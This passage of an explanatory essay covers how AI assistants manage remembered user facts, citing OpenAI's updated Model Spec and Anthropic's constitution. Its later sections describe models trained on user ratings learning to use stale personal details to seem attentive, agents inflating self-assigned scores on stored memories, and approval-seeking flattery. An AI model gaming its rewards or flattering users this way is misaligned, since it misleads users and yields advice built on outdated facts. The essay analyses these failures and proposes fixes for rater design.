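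Vijayvargiya and Lokesh made a more direct comparison using facts stored as text. They instructed a model to merge repeated facts, replace contradicted ones and give each fact a lifespan, for example 7 days for a transient fact and 3,650 days for a stable one. With these instructions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.50 and one with 122 billion scored 0.53. When they trained the small model to manage the store, it scored 0.55. The differences are close to the margin of error, but training appears to have made the small model about as good at this task as one 70 times its size.

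OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new version that has a section on using context and memories, and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report, models should weigh the usefulness of remembered information against risks such as the information being out of date. A model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available".

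KIberblick reports that a model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference and should distinguish what the user said from what the model inferred, because these mistakes make memories unreliable. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one example, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying one with changed bank details.

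An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already had models consider the time between messages when it was unclear whether a user had changed the subject, while leaning towards assuming that the earlier context still applied. That rule was about interpreting a conversation, so the 2026 guidance on outdated information is more relevant to Ines's job.

General principles still leave difficult cases open. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The example of the changed bank details arguably has an obvious answer too, since almost anyone would check them. An example about whether to use an eighteen-month-old record of the user's employer in a sleep plan would be more useful, because the right choice is a close call.

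Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) focuses on the factors Claude should weigh, with the aim that Claude understands them well enough to work out the rules itself. This could help in situations that no rule anticipates. But a model that cares about Ines's health still can't judge how reliable an old entry is without knowing how often people stop taking sertraline.

Publishing a principle doesn't ensure that models follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet the new Model Spec. It is exploring new training methods to help them internalise it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story. Developers can also combine training and prompting, using written principles to choose the better reply in each training pair and prompt instructions for preferences that vary between users, such as Ines's wish for fewer questions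 about recipes.

### Ratings that reward seeming to know the user

Developers also train models on people's ratings of replies, and these ratings can favour an assistant that seems to know the user well. Suppose 100 users like Ines ask for holiday ideas, and each reply opens by mentioning the user's remembered partner, as in "you and Sam". At the rate assumed earlier, 93 are still with that partner. If mentioning the partner earns 10 extra positive ratings from those 93, and all 7 who have separated give a negative rating, the net gain is still 3 ratings.

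Weighing the harm gives the opposite result. Using the earlier values, 0.5 for the benefit of a correct mention and 20 for the harm of a wrong one, the benefits total 46.5 and the harms 140. But a negative rating counts the same whether the mistake was trivial or painful, so training on these ratings would teach the model to use the name. Users could also rate a question lower than a confident answer, because they have to reply before getting help.

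Users can rate only what they notice, and Ines might not notice that a pension forecast uses an old employer's contributions. Paid raters may do no better if they see only the stored profile, because they cannot tell that it is out of date.

A similar problem can arise when a model rates its own memories. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that store past attempts at tasks with scores, often self-assigned, and use the scores to choose which attempts to reuse. The score then acts as a reward and can reinforce a solution that only appears to have worked. If an assistant scored stored facts this way, it could raise the score of "Lives with her partner Sam" each time Ines didn't complain about a holiday plan.

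Mowshowitz quotes the new Model Spec's warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities. On the day it published the Spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for free users of ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Flattery is a different fault from using a stale fact, but both can earn approval from someone who doesn't notice the harm.

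Developers can reduce the problem by telling paid raters what is currently true about an invented user, including changes the assistant doesn't know about. The raters can then judge how much harm a stale fact would cause, not only whether the reply seems attentive. They should also see cases where the fact is still true, so that they don't reward the assistant for doubting everything. For real users, a developer could ask for a second rating after the user has acted on the advice, when a mistake in a pension forecast or loan application is more likely to have been noticed.
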